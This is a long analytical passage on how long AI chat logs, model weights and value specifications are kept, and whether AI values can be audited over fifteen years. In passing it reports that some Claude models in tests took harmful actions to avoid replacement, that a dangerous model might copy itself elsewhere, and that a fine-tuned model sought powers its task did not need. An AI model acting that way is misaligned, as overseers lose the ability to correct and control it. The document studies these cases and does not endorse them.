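In a formal objection in June, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order broke its promises to hundreds of millions of users, who confide in ChatGPT about illnesses, relationships and business secrets. It also argued that the extra chats were unnecessary because it already held tens of billions that users had not deleted. Nobody could read that many, so both sides would have to work from a sample anyway. By OpenAI's account, the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the chats they wanted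 preserved had nothing to do with their claims. Out of a billion chats, the remaining 0.006 percent would still be 60,000.

The judge worried that someone who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be more likely to delete the chat afterwards, in which case a sample of the undeleted chats would understate the problem. OpenAI replied that the publishers had no evidence for this, and that the theory made no sense for business customers using the programming interface, who cannot ask for the deletion of particular logs. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

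Wang told the parties in May that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In August she approved a plan to sample the chats marked for deletion, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025). The two sides then negotiated an end to the general duty. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan say in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the court approved the deal on 9 October, with effect from 26 September. The duty to preserve new deletions had lasted 136 days.

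OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving output from certain accounts the parties had agreed on. In October 2025 Lightcap said the company still held a limited set of user data from April to September. The set probably includes April chats because they were still within the 30-day deletion window when the order arrived.

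The publishers and OpenAI then argued over how many chats the publishers could see. The publishers wanted 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. When the court ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million with identifying details removed, the company objected. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them. In early November the court had still not ruled on whether the case could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

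The order shows that a company can suspend deletion for a very large service at short notice, but the data kept under it would make a poor archive. The data covers a few months, leaves out European users, and sits in a separate system that only a small legal and security team can open, solely to meet legal obligations. OpenAI will have no obvious reason to keep it once the litigation is over.

Wang's question about bias matters for research too. People may be most likely to delete chats about illness, sex, debt or crime, the subjects on which a chatbot's values could matter most. A historian with only the chats that users kept might conclude that ChatGPT in 2025 mainly helped people with emails and homework. Comparing a small sample of deleted chats with the rest, as the court planned, would be one way to find out how misleading the kept chats were.

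### Cost

OpenAI told the court that full compliance would take months of engineering time, but the cost is blacked out in the public version of its filing. A rough calculation suggests that storage itself is seldom the problem. The table assumes a single copy stored at $20 per terabyte per month, with no change in price over fifteen years. The sizes are also assumptions, and the length of a chat is based on The Decoder's report that ChatGPT logs often exceed 5,000 words.

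| Record | Approximate size | Storage for 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the loan log: 200,000 entries of 2 kilobytes | 0.4 gigabytes | Less than $2 |
| 20 billion chats of 5,000 words | 600 terabytes | $2.2 million |
| One year of continuous video from one station camera | 20 terabytes | $72,000 |

The cost of storage gives the bank no reason to delete the log. But a city with 3,000 cameras would pay over $200 million to keep a year's video, so the only sensible choice would be to keep a sample.

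The larger expense is usually staff time. Employees have to separate the records that must be kept from those that must be deleted, answer people's requests to see or erase their data, and make sure the files still open after the original software has disappeared. The cost depends heavily on planning. A company can design its logging system to set aside one entry in twenty automatically, whereas OpenAI had to change a running service under a court order.

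### Security and trade secrets

Any stored record can be stolen. OpenAI describes itself as one of the most targeted organisations in the world, and cited this in arguing against handing over its users' chats. The risk grows the longer a record is kept. If a database has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach each year, a record kept for six months faces a risk of about 0.5 percent, and one kept for fifteen years faces about 14 percent. A breach in the fifteenth year could also expose everything the company had collected since the first.

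An archive can be less exposed than a working database. Because nobody needs it in a hurry, its keeper can store it offline, encrypt it and require two people to open it. Removing identifying details also helps, but removing too much can make the records unusable. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports an allegation that OpenAI's sample of 20 million chats contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable. Someone studying values would have the same problem with a chat about a family dispute if redaction software had removed every name, place and relationship.

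Trade secrets are a stronger concern for technical documentation. A competitor who obtained the loan screener's file could learn which inputs the screener relies on and how the company tuned it, and applicants could use the same information to game it. If companies expected outsiders to read their files, they might also write less in them, which would make the files less useful to future readers.

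But secrecy is a reason to restrict who reads a file, and the law already has ways to do that. Article 21 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep information they obtain from providers confidential. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts can limit access to documents and hearings or allow only redacted copies. Most technical secrets also become less valuable with age. The design of a 2035 loan screener would be worth a great deal to a competitor in 2036 but probably very little in 2050, so a company could agree to let researchers open the file after fifteen years without revealing much of value.

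## Whether the model itself is kept

The loan screener's technical file and event log would not settle whether the bank would have refused application 88213 if the applicant had lived in another district, because nobody submitted that version of the application. Statisticians call this a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened if one fact had been different.

A large log can partly show whether an applicant's district affected the score. A researcher could look for pairs of applicants with almost the same income and debts who lived in different districts, and compare their scores. This works tolerably if the system used four or five inputs and the log has 200,000 entries. With fifty inputs, close matches become rare, and two people who match on everything in the log might still differ in something it left out. If the old system could still be run, the researcher could instead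 change only the postcode on an application and see whether the score changed.

If the screener were a points table with a dozen rows, anyone with the table could recompute a score by hand. Nobody can do that for a model with billions of weights. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, conclude that answering a counterfactual question about such a model requires either the original model in working order or records of tests run while it still worked.

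### Rules that cover old versions

The AI Act doesn't require providers to keep a model's weights or a working endpoint, the address to which customers send requests when a model runs on someone else's servers. Ku and Siddiqui point out that providers can satisfy both the ten-year rule for documentation and the six-month rule for logs without keeping either. For example, the loan-screener company could delete version 4.2 in 2036 while keeping complete documentation until 2045.

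The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers the software itself. When a department uses proprietary components in an automated decision system, the supplier must deliver every released version to the department, which must safeguard them all. The government also keeps the right to access and test these systems. The directive's 2021 text tied that right to specific needs, such as an audit, an investigation or a court case, and allowed outside reviewers to take part.

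A Canadian department that followed this rule would be much better able than the bank to repeat the postcode experiment. But the clause on safeguarding doesn't specify a number of years. It is also better suited to a program that the department installs than to a model that a supplier runs on its own servers. In that case, the supplier may never hand over the weights, and the department might have only a contract and an endpoint.

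### How long hosted models last

Many AI products send their requests to a general-purpose model hosted by another company, which decides when to retire it. Ku and Siddiqui report Siddiqui's census of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The census is a sample, two of its retirement dates were only planned, and its release dates may not match the first day a model was available on a given platform. At the median pace, a bank that always moved to the next model would use about eleven models between 2035 and 2050.

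According to *Model deprecations* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and requests to the model fail after that. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, whose technical name includes the date 5 August 2025, on 5 August 2026. Other platforms can keep a model for longer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was retired from Anthropic's own platforms in February 2026 but remained available on Google Cloud, so a useful log would record the platform as well as the version.

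Scientists already have trouble re-running old models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34.3 percent of these relied on at least one model that its provider had shut down. Only 14 percent of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. If a bank's log recorded only "GPT-4", a later reader would likewise not know which of several models to look for.

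A model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) gave AI models the same invented start-up pitch with different founder names and universities, and asked whether to invest and how much. Three of the four models tested in September 2025 were no longer available in the same way a year later. The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name, and Facchini sent it the same 5,400 prompts again.

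In 2025 the model had given founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than founders from less famous ones. In 2026 the gap was €12,966, and a bonus for founders with French names had disappeared. The nine effects Facchini measured had together changed by more than chance would explain, although no single change passed the strictest statistical test. A repeat of the 2026 test five weeks later gave nearly the same results, so ordinary variation is a less likely explanation. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or changed how it ran it.

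In a clearer case, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026. Facchini found the change in Google's changelog, but nothing in the model's responses showed it. Anyone who used the old name to re-run an old decision would get an answer from the newer model.

### Testing the replacement instead

If the old model is no longer available, the obvious substitute is the one its provider recommends. Ku and Siddiqui report evidence on this from models hosted by Groq, a company that runs other developers' models. Siddiqui had asked four models to approve or decline the same 50 cases. Each model answered every case three times, and its most frequent answer counted as its decision.

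Siddiqui had first mistakenly presented the pairs as older models and their successors. Each pair was a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and OpenAI had released both models in one pair on the same day. Ku then took Siddiqui's published answers and paired the models according to Groq's advice on replacements. Groq recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as one of two replacements for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Switching from Llama to GPT-OSS reversed 19 of the 50 decisions, or 38 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 25.9 to 51.8).

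| | GPT-OSS 120B approved | GPT-OSS 120B declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B approved | 5 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B declined | 1 | 26 |

Almost all the reversals were from approval to refusal. The old model approved 23 cases, and the replacement approved only five of those. On Groq's other recommended path, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-OSS 20B, 32 decisions changed. That result is harder to interpret because the old model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so nearly every change had to be a new refusal.

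Siddiqui used the three repetitions to check for random variation, and ran the models at temperature zero, the setting meant to make answers as repeatable as possible. The decision varied in only four of the 200 pairings of a model with a case, so random variation explains very little of the 38 percent. The wording of the models' stated reasons changed in 64 of the pairings. A reworded reason can mean the same thing, but a reason stored in a log is still weak evidence of why a system decided as it did.

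The main weakness of the comparison is that the models ran with different settings, which may have caused some of the reversals. Llama could write at most 120 tokens (words or parts of words), while GPT-OSS could write up to 900 and had a setting for how much it should reason. Ku also chose these pairings after the data existed, and 50 cases on one host cannot give a general rate for model replacements. The result is still a reason not to assume that a replacement behaves like the old model, but it is not evidence about which model made better decisions.

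Facchini's results suggest that later models can preserve some information about earlier ones. The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 test runs, across five companies and 13 months. A researcher who had only the successors could have guessed correctly that the earlier models shared it. But the preference took a different form in the successors. The older DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. The newer one funded them 33 points more often, while the difference in amount fell to about €9,000. The results also span only 13 months, which is much shorter than fifteen years.

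### Running the tests before the model goes

Ku and Siddiqui propose that organisations prepare a "Verification-Time Preservation Package" for important decisions made with AI. It would record the input, the instructions to the model, the policy in force, the evidence the model used, the tools it could call and the outcome. It would also identify the model, its settings and, where possible, the system it ran on. Digital fingerprints of the files would let a later reader detect any changes. If someone claims to have verified the package independently, it must include that person's own signature.

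The package would also contain counterfactual tests. For the loan screener, the bank might take 2,000 applications in March 2035, submit each one twice with only the postcode changed, and store every pair of answers. If 80 decisions changed, a reader in 2050 could check the recorded rate of 4 percent against the stored answers without the model.

The paper recommends that testers decide on the changes, the analysis and the smallest difference that matters before they see any results. Testers should also measure how often the model changes its answer to an identical input. Thirty identical answers in a row are still compatible with a true variation rate of about 11 percent. It takes 157 identical answers to bring the upper limit below 2.4 percent, assuming each run is independent. If the difference can't be distinguished from the noise, testers should treat the test as inconclusive.

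This is a good way to preserve answers to questions that people are already asking, but it doesn't help with a question that someone first thinks of in 2044. The authors accept this limit, and their package has a place for untested questions. They have checked its file format on a sample package but have not reported a trial in a working organisation.

The notice period may be the last chance to run such tests. Sixty days is plenty for a bank that has its test cases ready, but it could be tight if the bank first has to find out which of its products use the model. Facchini found stated notice periods of up to six months, but in the two cases where he could check, OpenAI and Mistral had promised six months and gave three.

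### What developers promise to keep

Retiring a model does not necessarily destroy it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every model the company has released publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The company gives four reasons: research on past models, some users' attachment to them, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and safety, because some Claude models in tests took harmful actions to avoid replacement.

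Keeping a model's weights is cheap compared with keeping the model in service. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing it for fifteen years would cost about $500. To offer models to the public, a company needs computers ready to run each one, and according to Anthropic, that cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

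Anthropic's promise to preserve weights gives outsiders no right to use them. The company has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can apply for API access. Anthropic does not commit to keeping every later model available in this way. A researcher who wanted to test another retired Claude model in 2050 would need the company's cooperation, and might be investigating something it would prefer to leave alone.

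Anthropic also writes a report on each model it retires, which includes staff interviews with the model about its development and use. The transcripts could show a later reader how the model talked about values, but they would be poor evidence of how it treated loan applicants.

The company's pledge doesn't name anyone to take over the weights if the company fails. In a bankruptcy, the weights could be among its most valuable assets, and a buyer might keep them secret, alter them or delete them. The Decoder reports that the company has repeated the commitment in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave. That makes it more embarrassing for the company to quietly drop the commitment, but doesn't make anyone else responsible for keeping the weights.

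Anthropic seems to have gone further than its competitors, at least at first. In November 2025, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, on OpenAI's developer forum, an independent developer named Lify asked OpenAI to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights of retired models.

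Some models may be too dangerous to keep. *On model weight preservation* considers a model that turns out to be good at something like building biological weapons. If the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights could be reckless, since criminals might steal them or the AI might copy itself elsewhere. This is little reason to delete a small loan screener. But an ordinary hiring tool may depend on a very capable general-purpose model, and then the file that holds the evidence about hiring also holds the dangerous capability.

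### Open weights

A model whose weights are freely available online can still be used after its developer stops supporting it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists retirement dates for commercial models but treats open-weight models as having no set date. Groq, for example, retired Llama 3.3 70B from its service, but anyone with the files and suitable hardware can still run it.

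Popular open models will probably survive to 2050 because so many people have copies. The versions used to make decisions are more likely to be lost. If the loan-screener company trained an open model further on its own records, the original model would still be public, but the company might hold the only copy of the version that refused application 88213.

Dong and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data and code. Even if the right version of a model survives, a researcher could therefore establish that it penalised a district but might not be able to trace the penalty to its source.

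### Why the same weights can behave differently

An AI system includes more than its weights. A bank might give a general-purpose model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that include a sentence about treating recent movers with caution. The model might look up local arrears figures before it answers, or call a separate program to check an applicant's income. A researcher without the instructions, the figures for March 2035 and the other program would be testing a different system from the one the bank used.

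Companies change these surroundings without changing the model itself. Facchini cites Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic redeployed in July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and that this can alter a model's output.

Hardware can also affect a model's output. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. For the loan screener, this would matter only near the cut-off, where a score of 0.4499 on one machine might be 0.4501 on another. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word, and every later word depends on that word.

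A researcher can check whether a rebuilt system is close enough by giving it the original applications and comparing its decisions with those in the log. If 9,960 out of 10,000 decisions match, a postcode effect of 4 percent is well above the error, though an effect of half a percent would be doubtful. If only 9,000 match, something important is missing from the rebuilt system. A bank that kept the weights but deleted its log after six months could not run this check unless it had set some test cases aside.

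## What a fifteen-year check would need and what would survive

A rebuilt copy of the 2035 loan screener would show how one system used to behave. But people who ask in 2050 whether AI systems still respect the values of 2035 may want to know whether the systems of 2050 meet the 2035 standard (a compliance check), whether adherence to it has risen or fallen (a trend check), or what happened in the years between (a history check). These checks need different evidence, and today's retention periods would leave much more of the evidence needed for a compliance check than for a history check.

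### What each check needs

The bank promised on 1 January 2035 that a person would consider every refusal. Suppose its log records how long the loan officer had each application open, and the bank also wrote down a scoring rule that a refusal breaks the promise if the officer had the application open for less than 60 seconds. By that rule, 5 percent of refusals broke the promise in 2035 and 20 percent in 2050. These figures are illustrative, like all the bank's figures below.

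To check compliance, an auditor in 2050 needs the promise, the rule and a sample of recent refusals. The bank fails this check because the promise covers every refusal. To check the trend, the auditor also needs a baseline from 2035, measured by the same rule. With that baseline, the auditor can report that the rate has quadrupled.

Many histories could produce these two rates. Breaches may have risen by half a point every six months and still be rising. Or they may have jumped to 35 percent in 2041, when the bank cut staff, and fallen ever since as new management worked to fix the problem. A smooth path is not a safe assumption. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models and finds that their measured values shifted from one generation to the next and that the path varied between models.

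| Input | Compliance check | Trend check | History check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated standard | The 2035 text | The 2035 text | The 2035 text and every revision |
| Sample of decisions, with context | From 2050 | From 2035 and 2050 | From every period in between as well |
| System version and settings | In 2050 | In 2035 and 2050 | Every change, with its date |
| Scoring rule | One that applies the 2035 text | The same rule for both samples | The same rule for every sample |
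| Count of all decisions | For 2050 | For 2035 and 2050 | For every period |

The context has to include what people did. For human oversight, IAPP (an association of privacy professionals) wants a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns companies that an organisational chart is not enough.

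A log may need to record a model's settings as well as its version number. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it would take resources or powers that its task didn't need. Its share of acceptable answers was 30.4 percentage points below that of the same model trained on correct advice when step-by-step reasoning was switched off, but 1.2 points below, within the noise, when reasoning was switched on. If a log left out the reasoning setting, a later reader could mistake a change of setting for a change of values, or miss a real change.

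Providers can also change how a setting works. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a hosted model set to low effort reasoned before answering in 59 percent of runs in June and in none later, though the model's name had not changed. The study recommends recording the date and some reference behaviour along with the model's name.

The scoring rule can determine whether a bias appears to have grown or shrunk. In Facchini's start-up experiment, Mistral's older model gave founders from elite universities an average of €24,084 more than other founders. Its successor, tested a year later, gave them €19,691 more, a drop small enough to be due to chance. But the successor's awards varied much less overall, and Facchini's main measure divides the gap by that variation. On that measure, the preference more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51. Both calculations are correct,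 so a reader in 2050 who found only the figure 0.23 would also need the rule behind it to make a fair comparison.

The count of all decisions shows how much of the evidence is missing. Suppose the bank refused 60,000 people in 2035, but the only refusals that survive are 300 that applicants complained about. If 60 of those broke the promise, the rate among the surviving records is 20 percent, the same as in 2050, and the bank would seem not to have changed. But if none of the other 59,700 refusals broke the promise, the true rate in 2035 was 0.1 percent.

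### Who would keep the 2035 standard

All three checks need the 2035 text, but the AI Act does not require anyone to write or keep such a statement of values. The closest existing documents are the specifications in which some AI developers describe how their models should behave.

OpenAI keeps released versions of its specification, the Model Spec, in a public repository and has put the text in the public domain, so anyone can copy it. As of October 2025, the archive started with the second release, of 12 February 2025, and did not include the first, from 2024. Other copies of such a widely read document surely exist, but a less famous company's first version could easily have been lost.

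OpenAI's Model Spec changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a revision on 18 August that clarified some principles for teenagers and removed guidance written for older models. Ten weeks later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. If this pace continues, several versions could apply during 2035, so a check against that year's standard would need an exact date.

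A reader also needs both versions to tell a change of values from a change of wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the previous version. Many passages had been moved or reworded, but he judged the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

Anthropic has changed the format of Claude's constitution, which makes versions harder to compare. According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 constitution was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its January 2026 replacement is a detailed document that explains what Claude is and how it should behave, so a principle on the old list may have no exact counterpart in the new text. Anyone is free to copy Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). TechInformed reports that the company promises to keep an up-to-date version on its website, but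 that promise doesn't cover superseded versions.

Even a complete archive would contain standards that follow the models closely. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the text to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead. When training accidentally teaches a model something that conflicts with the text, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model or the text. This is a sensible way to keep a working document accurate, but if a company did it for fifteen years, its 2050 models could score very well against its 2050 text however far both had moved from where they started.

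OpenAI's scores show a mild version of the problem. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested models of different ages against the current text. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. They expect part of the rise to come from changes in the text since the older models were trained, and OpenAI calls this effect small. That may well be true after two years, but the effect could be large after fifteen. The test also judges old models by a new standard, whereas a check of 2035 values would do the opposite, so GPT-4o's 72 percent doesn't measure how well it followed the 2024 text.

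The text alone may not settle how to score an answer either. Each of the 596 prompts in the test comes with a short note on what counts as compliance in that case. Guo and Wolfe report that the AI model that grades the answers was more accurate with these notes, though they write that the Model Spec should be enough in theory. They also plan to change the prompts as the Model Spec changes. A reader in 2050 who had the 2035 text but not the notes would have to guess how people applied it at the time.

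The EU's AI Office could also keep copies of specifications outside developers' control. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires companies to submit their specifications to the office. Chan also warns that pressure to report good adherence could lead developers to make their specifications vaguer or leave out the hard parts. A vague specification could still be archived, but it would be much less useful as a baseline.

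None of these documents contains the bank's promise. Developers serve many kinds of customers and are unlikely to write rules for loan refusals, so Chan suggests specifications from the companies that build on or deploy a model could be more useful. Unless the bank publishes its promise, the only copies may be in its own files.

### What the legal minimums secure on 1 January 2050

Suppose an AI system enters the market on 1 January 2035 and starts making decisions the same day. Its logs come under the AI Act's own six-month minimum and its technical documentation under the ten-year rule. The provider never substantially modifies the system, and everyone deletes each record as soon as the Act permits.

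| Record | Duty to keep it ends |
|---|---|
| Log entry of 1 January 2035 | July 2035 |
| Technical documentation of the system launched on 1 January 2035 | January 2045 |
| Technical documentation of a system launched on 1 January 2040 | January 2050 |
| Log entry of 1 July 2049 | January 2050 |

On 1 January 2050, the Act therefore requires companies to keep documentation only for systems launched since the start of 2040, and log entries only from July 2049 onward. It doesn't require them to keep the old model. Some sector rules require longer retention, and careful companies may keep more than they must.

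This is nearly enough for a compliance check. At 60,000 refusals a year, six months of logs contain about 30,000 refusals. The bank may no longer have the system's technical documentation, but the auditor doesn't need it to score what the officers did. The weak point is the 2035 promise, perhaps a page long, which no retention rule covers.

A trend check would have no guaranteed data from 2035. The oldest test reports the Act still guaranteed would date from around 2040, so the longest trend anyone could count on would cover about ten years. It would also cover only what providers had chosen to test on systems launched in 2040, which excludes the loan screener from 2035. For a history check, the guaranteed log would cover only six months of the fifteen years.

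### Passing results from one auditor to the next

A defender of the current periods could argue that nobody needs fifteen-year-old logs if auditors work in succession. Each auditor would measure the system while the records still exist, write a report and hand it to the next. A report of a few pages need not contain anybody's income or postcode, so the privacy objection to keeping it for decades is weak. At least one city already requires regular audits by law. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission independent bias audits of AI hiring tools, and each result counts as evidence for up to a year, according to Facchini.

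The number of handovers depends on how long the records last. With ten-year files, two links can cover fifteen years. An auditor in 2044 could compare that year's file with the one from 2035, and an auditor in 2050 could compare that year's file with the one from 2044. Six-month logs would require thirty links, and each auditor would have to work in the last days before the oldest entries disappear. If each comparison used a full month of decisions at each end, the midpoints of the two months would be only five months apart, and the chain would need 36 links.

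A long chain of reports is fragile if each gives only the change since the last one, because losing a single report breaks the chain. If each handover has a 98 percent chance of success, two in a row succeed 96 percent of the time, but thirty in a row only 55 percent.

The auditors can avoid this by repeating the original 2035 result and scoring rule in every report. A missing report from 2041 would then leave a gap in the history but would not affect the comparison between 2035 and 2050. With this approach the chain of reports is hardly necessary, since somebody could just keep the 2035 report. That report would cover only the questions the 2035 auditor thought to ask, but it would be just as useful for those in 2050.

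### How many decisions it takes to see a change

A chain of short comparisons has a statistical weakness too. A common formula for the number of cases needed to compare two rates is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of cases from each period, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The figure 1.96 gives at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a change when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂.

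For the bank's rise from 5 to 20 percent, the squared term is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.2075 and the squared difference is 0.0225. That gives 73 refusals from each period, which an auditor could read in a week. If the same rise happens in thirty equal steps, detecting the first step, from 5 to 5.5 percent, takes about 31,200 refusals from each period.

| Change in the rate | Cases needed from each period |
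|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 73 |
| 5% to 10% | 432 |
| 84% to 87% | About 2,160 |
| 0.4% to 0.9% | About 4,000 |
| 5% to 5.5% | About 31,200 |

The requirement grows so fast because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The bank refuses about 30,000 people in six months, so an auditor who scored every refusal in two successive half-years would still have slightly too few. A six-month log also never covers both half-years at once.

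The 84 and 87 percent in the table are OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. With only 596 prompts, the difference between them could easily be chance. Because both models answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison could require fewer prompts than the formula suggests. The change from 0.4 to 0.9 percent is a hypothetical example from Kaplan, who notes that published rates of harmful behaviour in open models are often below 1 percent. Kaplan concludes that most such readings, for a single model and a single change, are too small for the measurement to resolve.

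The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. Facchini sent each model 5,400 prompts, but these used only 36 founder names. The fall in GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities was statistically significant when every prompt was counted separately (p = 0.029 after correction for multiple tests), but far from significant when each name was treated as one unit (p = 0.585). In Kaplan's data, differently worded versions of the same question made the variance of a comparison up to three times larger. If the bank's refusals cluster in the same way, because a few hurried officers handle many of them, the auditor might need over 200 cases instead of 73.

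Suppose each of the thirty auditors scores 1,000 refusals from each period. The first auditor has about a 7 percent chance of finding a significant rise, compared with 2.5 percent if nothing had changed. The chance is slightly lower for later auditors, because estimates of higher rates vary more. Most of the thirty would report no significant change while the rate quadrupled. An auditor who compared 1,000 refusals with the original 2035 sample would have a better than 80 percent chance of noticing the rise by the middle of 2038, when the rate reached 8.5 percent.

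The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a similar failure in 1995 and called it the shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there, so stocks could collapse over several careers without anyone recording it. People who audit AI systems change jobs more often than fisheries scientists retire, so their baselines could shift faster.

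### When errors cancel and when they build up

Whether a chain of audits can be trusted depends mainly on what each auditor does with the previous scores. If every auditor applies the 2035 rule and carries the earlier scores forward unchanged, mistakes in the middle disappear. Write m₀ for the 2035 rate and m₃₀ for the 2050 rate. The thirty changes add up like this:

(m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (m₃₀ − m₂₉) = m₃₀ − m₀

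Suppose the auditor in January 2041 reports 14 percent when the true figure is 11. The reported rise up to that point will be three points too large, and the next reported change will be three points too small. These errors cancel when the changes are added up, so only mistakes in the first and last measurements affect the total change by 2050.

A constant flaw in the scoring does limited harm for a related reason. Kaplan argues that an AI judge need not be perfect, or even as capable as the model it scores, because its errors cancel if they are the same before and after a change. This is right if the system hasn't changed, since even a bad judge will then show no difference. If the system has changed, the errors may cancel only partly. For example, if the true breach rate rose from 5 percent in 2035 to 20 percent in 2050, a judge that misses one breach in five would record 4 percent and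 16 percent, a rise of 12 points instead of 15. Kaplan acknowledges that the judge would also miss a change that occurred only in behavior it can't detect.

An AI judge may change within fifteen years, or even within two months. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. The experiment's main measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was zero in all eight runs in June, with the same protocol and model name. The paper's explanation is a silent update to the model. If that had happened between two audits of the bank, the new auditor could have mistaken a change in the judge for a change in the loan screener.

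Errors build up when each auditor applies a new standard. Suppose the bank keeps its log for ten years, so two links are enough. In 2043 the auditor decides that 40 seconds is long enough to consider a refusal, and in 2050 another auditor decides that 20 seconds is enough. The table shows what share of refusals would fail under each rule.

| Refusals from | 60-second rule | 40-second rule | 20-second rule |
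|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 2043 | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| 2050 | 20% | 12% | 5% |

If each auditor publishes only the current rate by the current rule, the published rates would be 5, 7 and 5 percent, and the bank would seem to have ended where it began. More careful auditors would re-score the previous sample by their own rule before comparing. The 2043 auditor would then find a rise from 3 to 7 percent, and the 2050 auditor a rise from 3 to 5 percent, for a total of 6 points. By the 2035 rule, the rate rose 15 points, so the total is 9 points too low as an answer to the question about 2035, even though each auditor scored both samples by the same rule.

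The later auditors may have had good reasons for changing the rule. By 2050, officers might have software that summarises an application so well that 20 seconds is enough. An auditor who believes this should say so and report the results under both rules, because readers can't judge the new rule without seeing the result under the old one.

Random error can also build up, even if nobody changes the rule. Suppose each of the thirty auditors draws a new sample of 1,000 refusals from both periods and passes on only the difference. The sampling errors accumulate, so the sum of the thirty differences has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, which is larger than the whole 15-point rise. A direct comparison of 1,000 refusals from 2035 with 1,000 from 2050 has a margin of about 3 points.

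Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem. A basket of goods from 2035 would be a poor guide to prices in 2050, because people will have stopped buying some of those goods. So statisticians often chain their indices, which means multiplying together many short-term changes and updating the basket as they go. Auditors might want to do the same, since some test cases from 2035 will make no sense fifteen years later.

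But chaining can show a change where there was none. Suppose a shop sells 10 packets of coffee and 10 of tea a week at €1 each. In a sale week coffee costs 50 cents, and customers buy 30 packets of coffee and 5 of tea. The next week, coffee returns to €1. If each weekly change is weighted by what customers bought at its start, the index falls by 25 percent and then rises by 75 percent. Together these changes give a rise of 31 percent (0.75 × 1.75 = 1.31), although both prices are back where they started. In 2011 the economists Lorraine Ivancic, Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox proposed a remedy that directly compares all the periods in a moving window, not only neighbouring ones. This works because the old prices and quantities are still on file.

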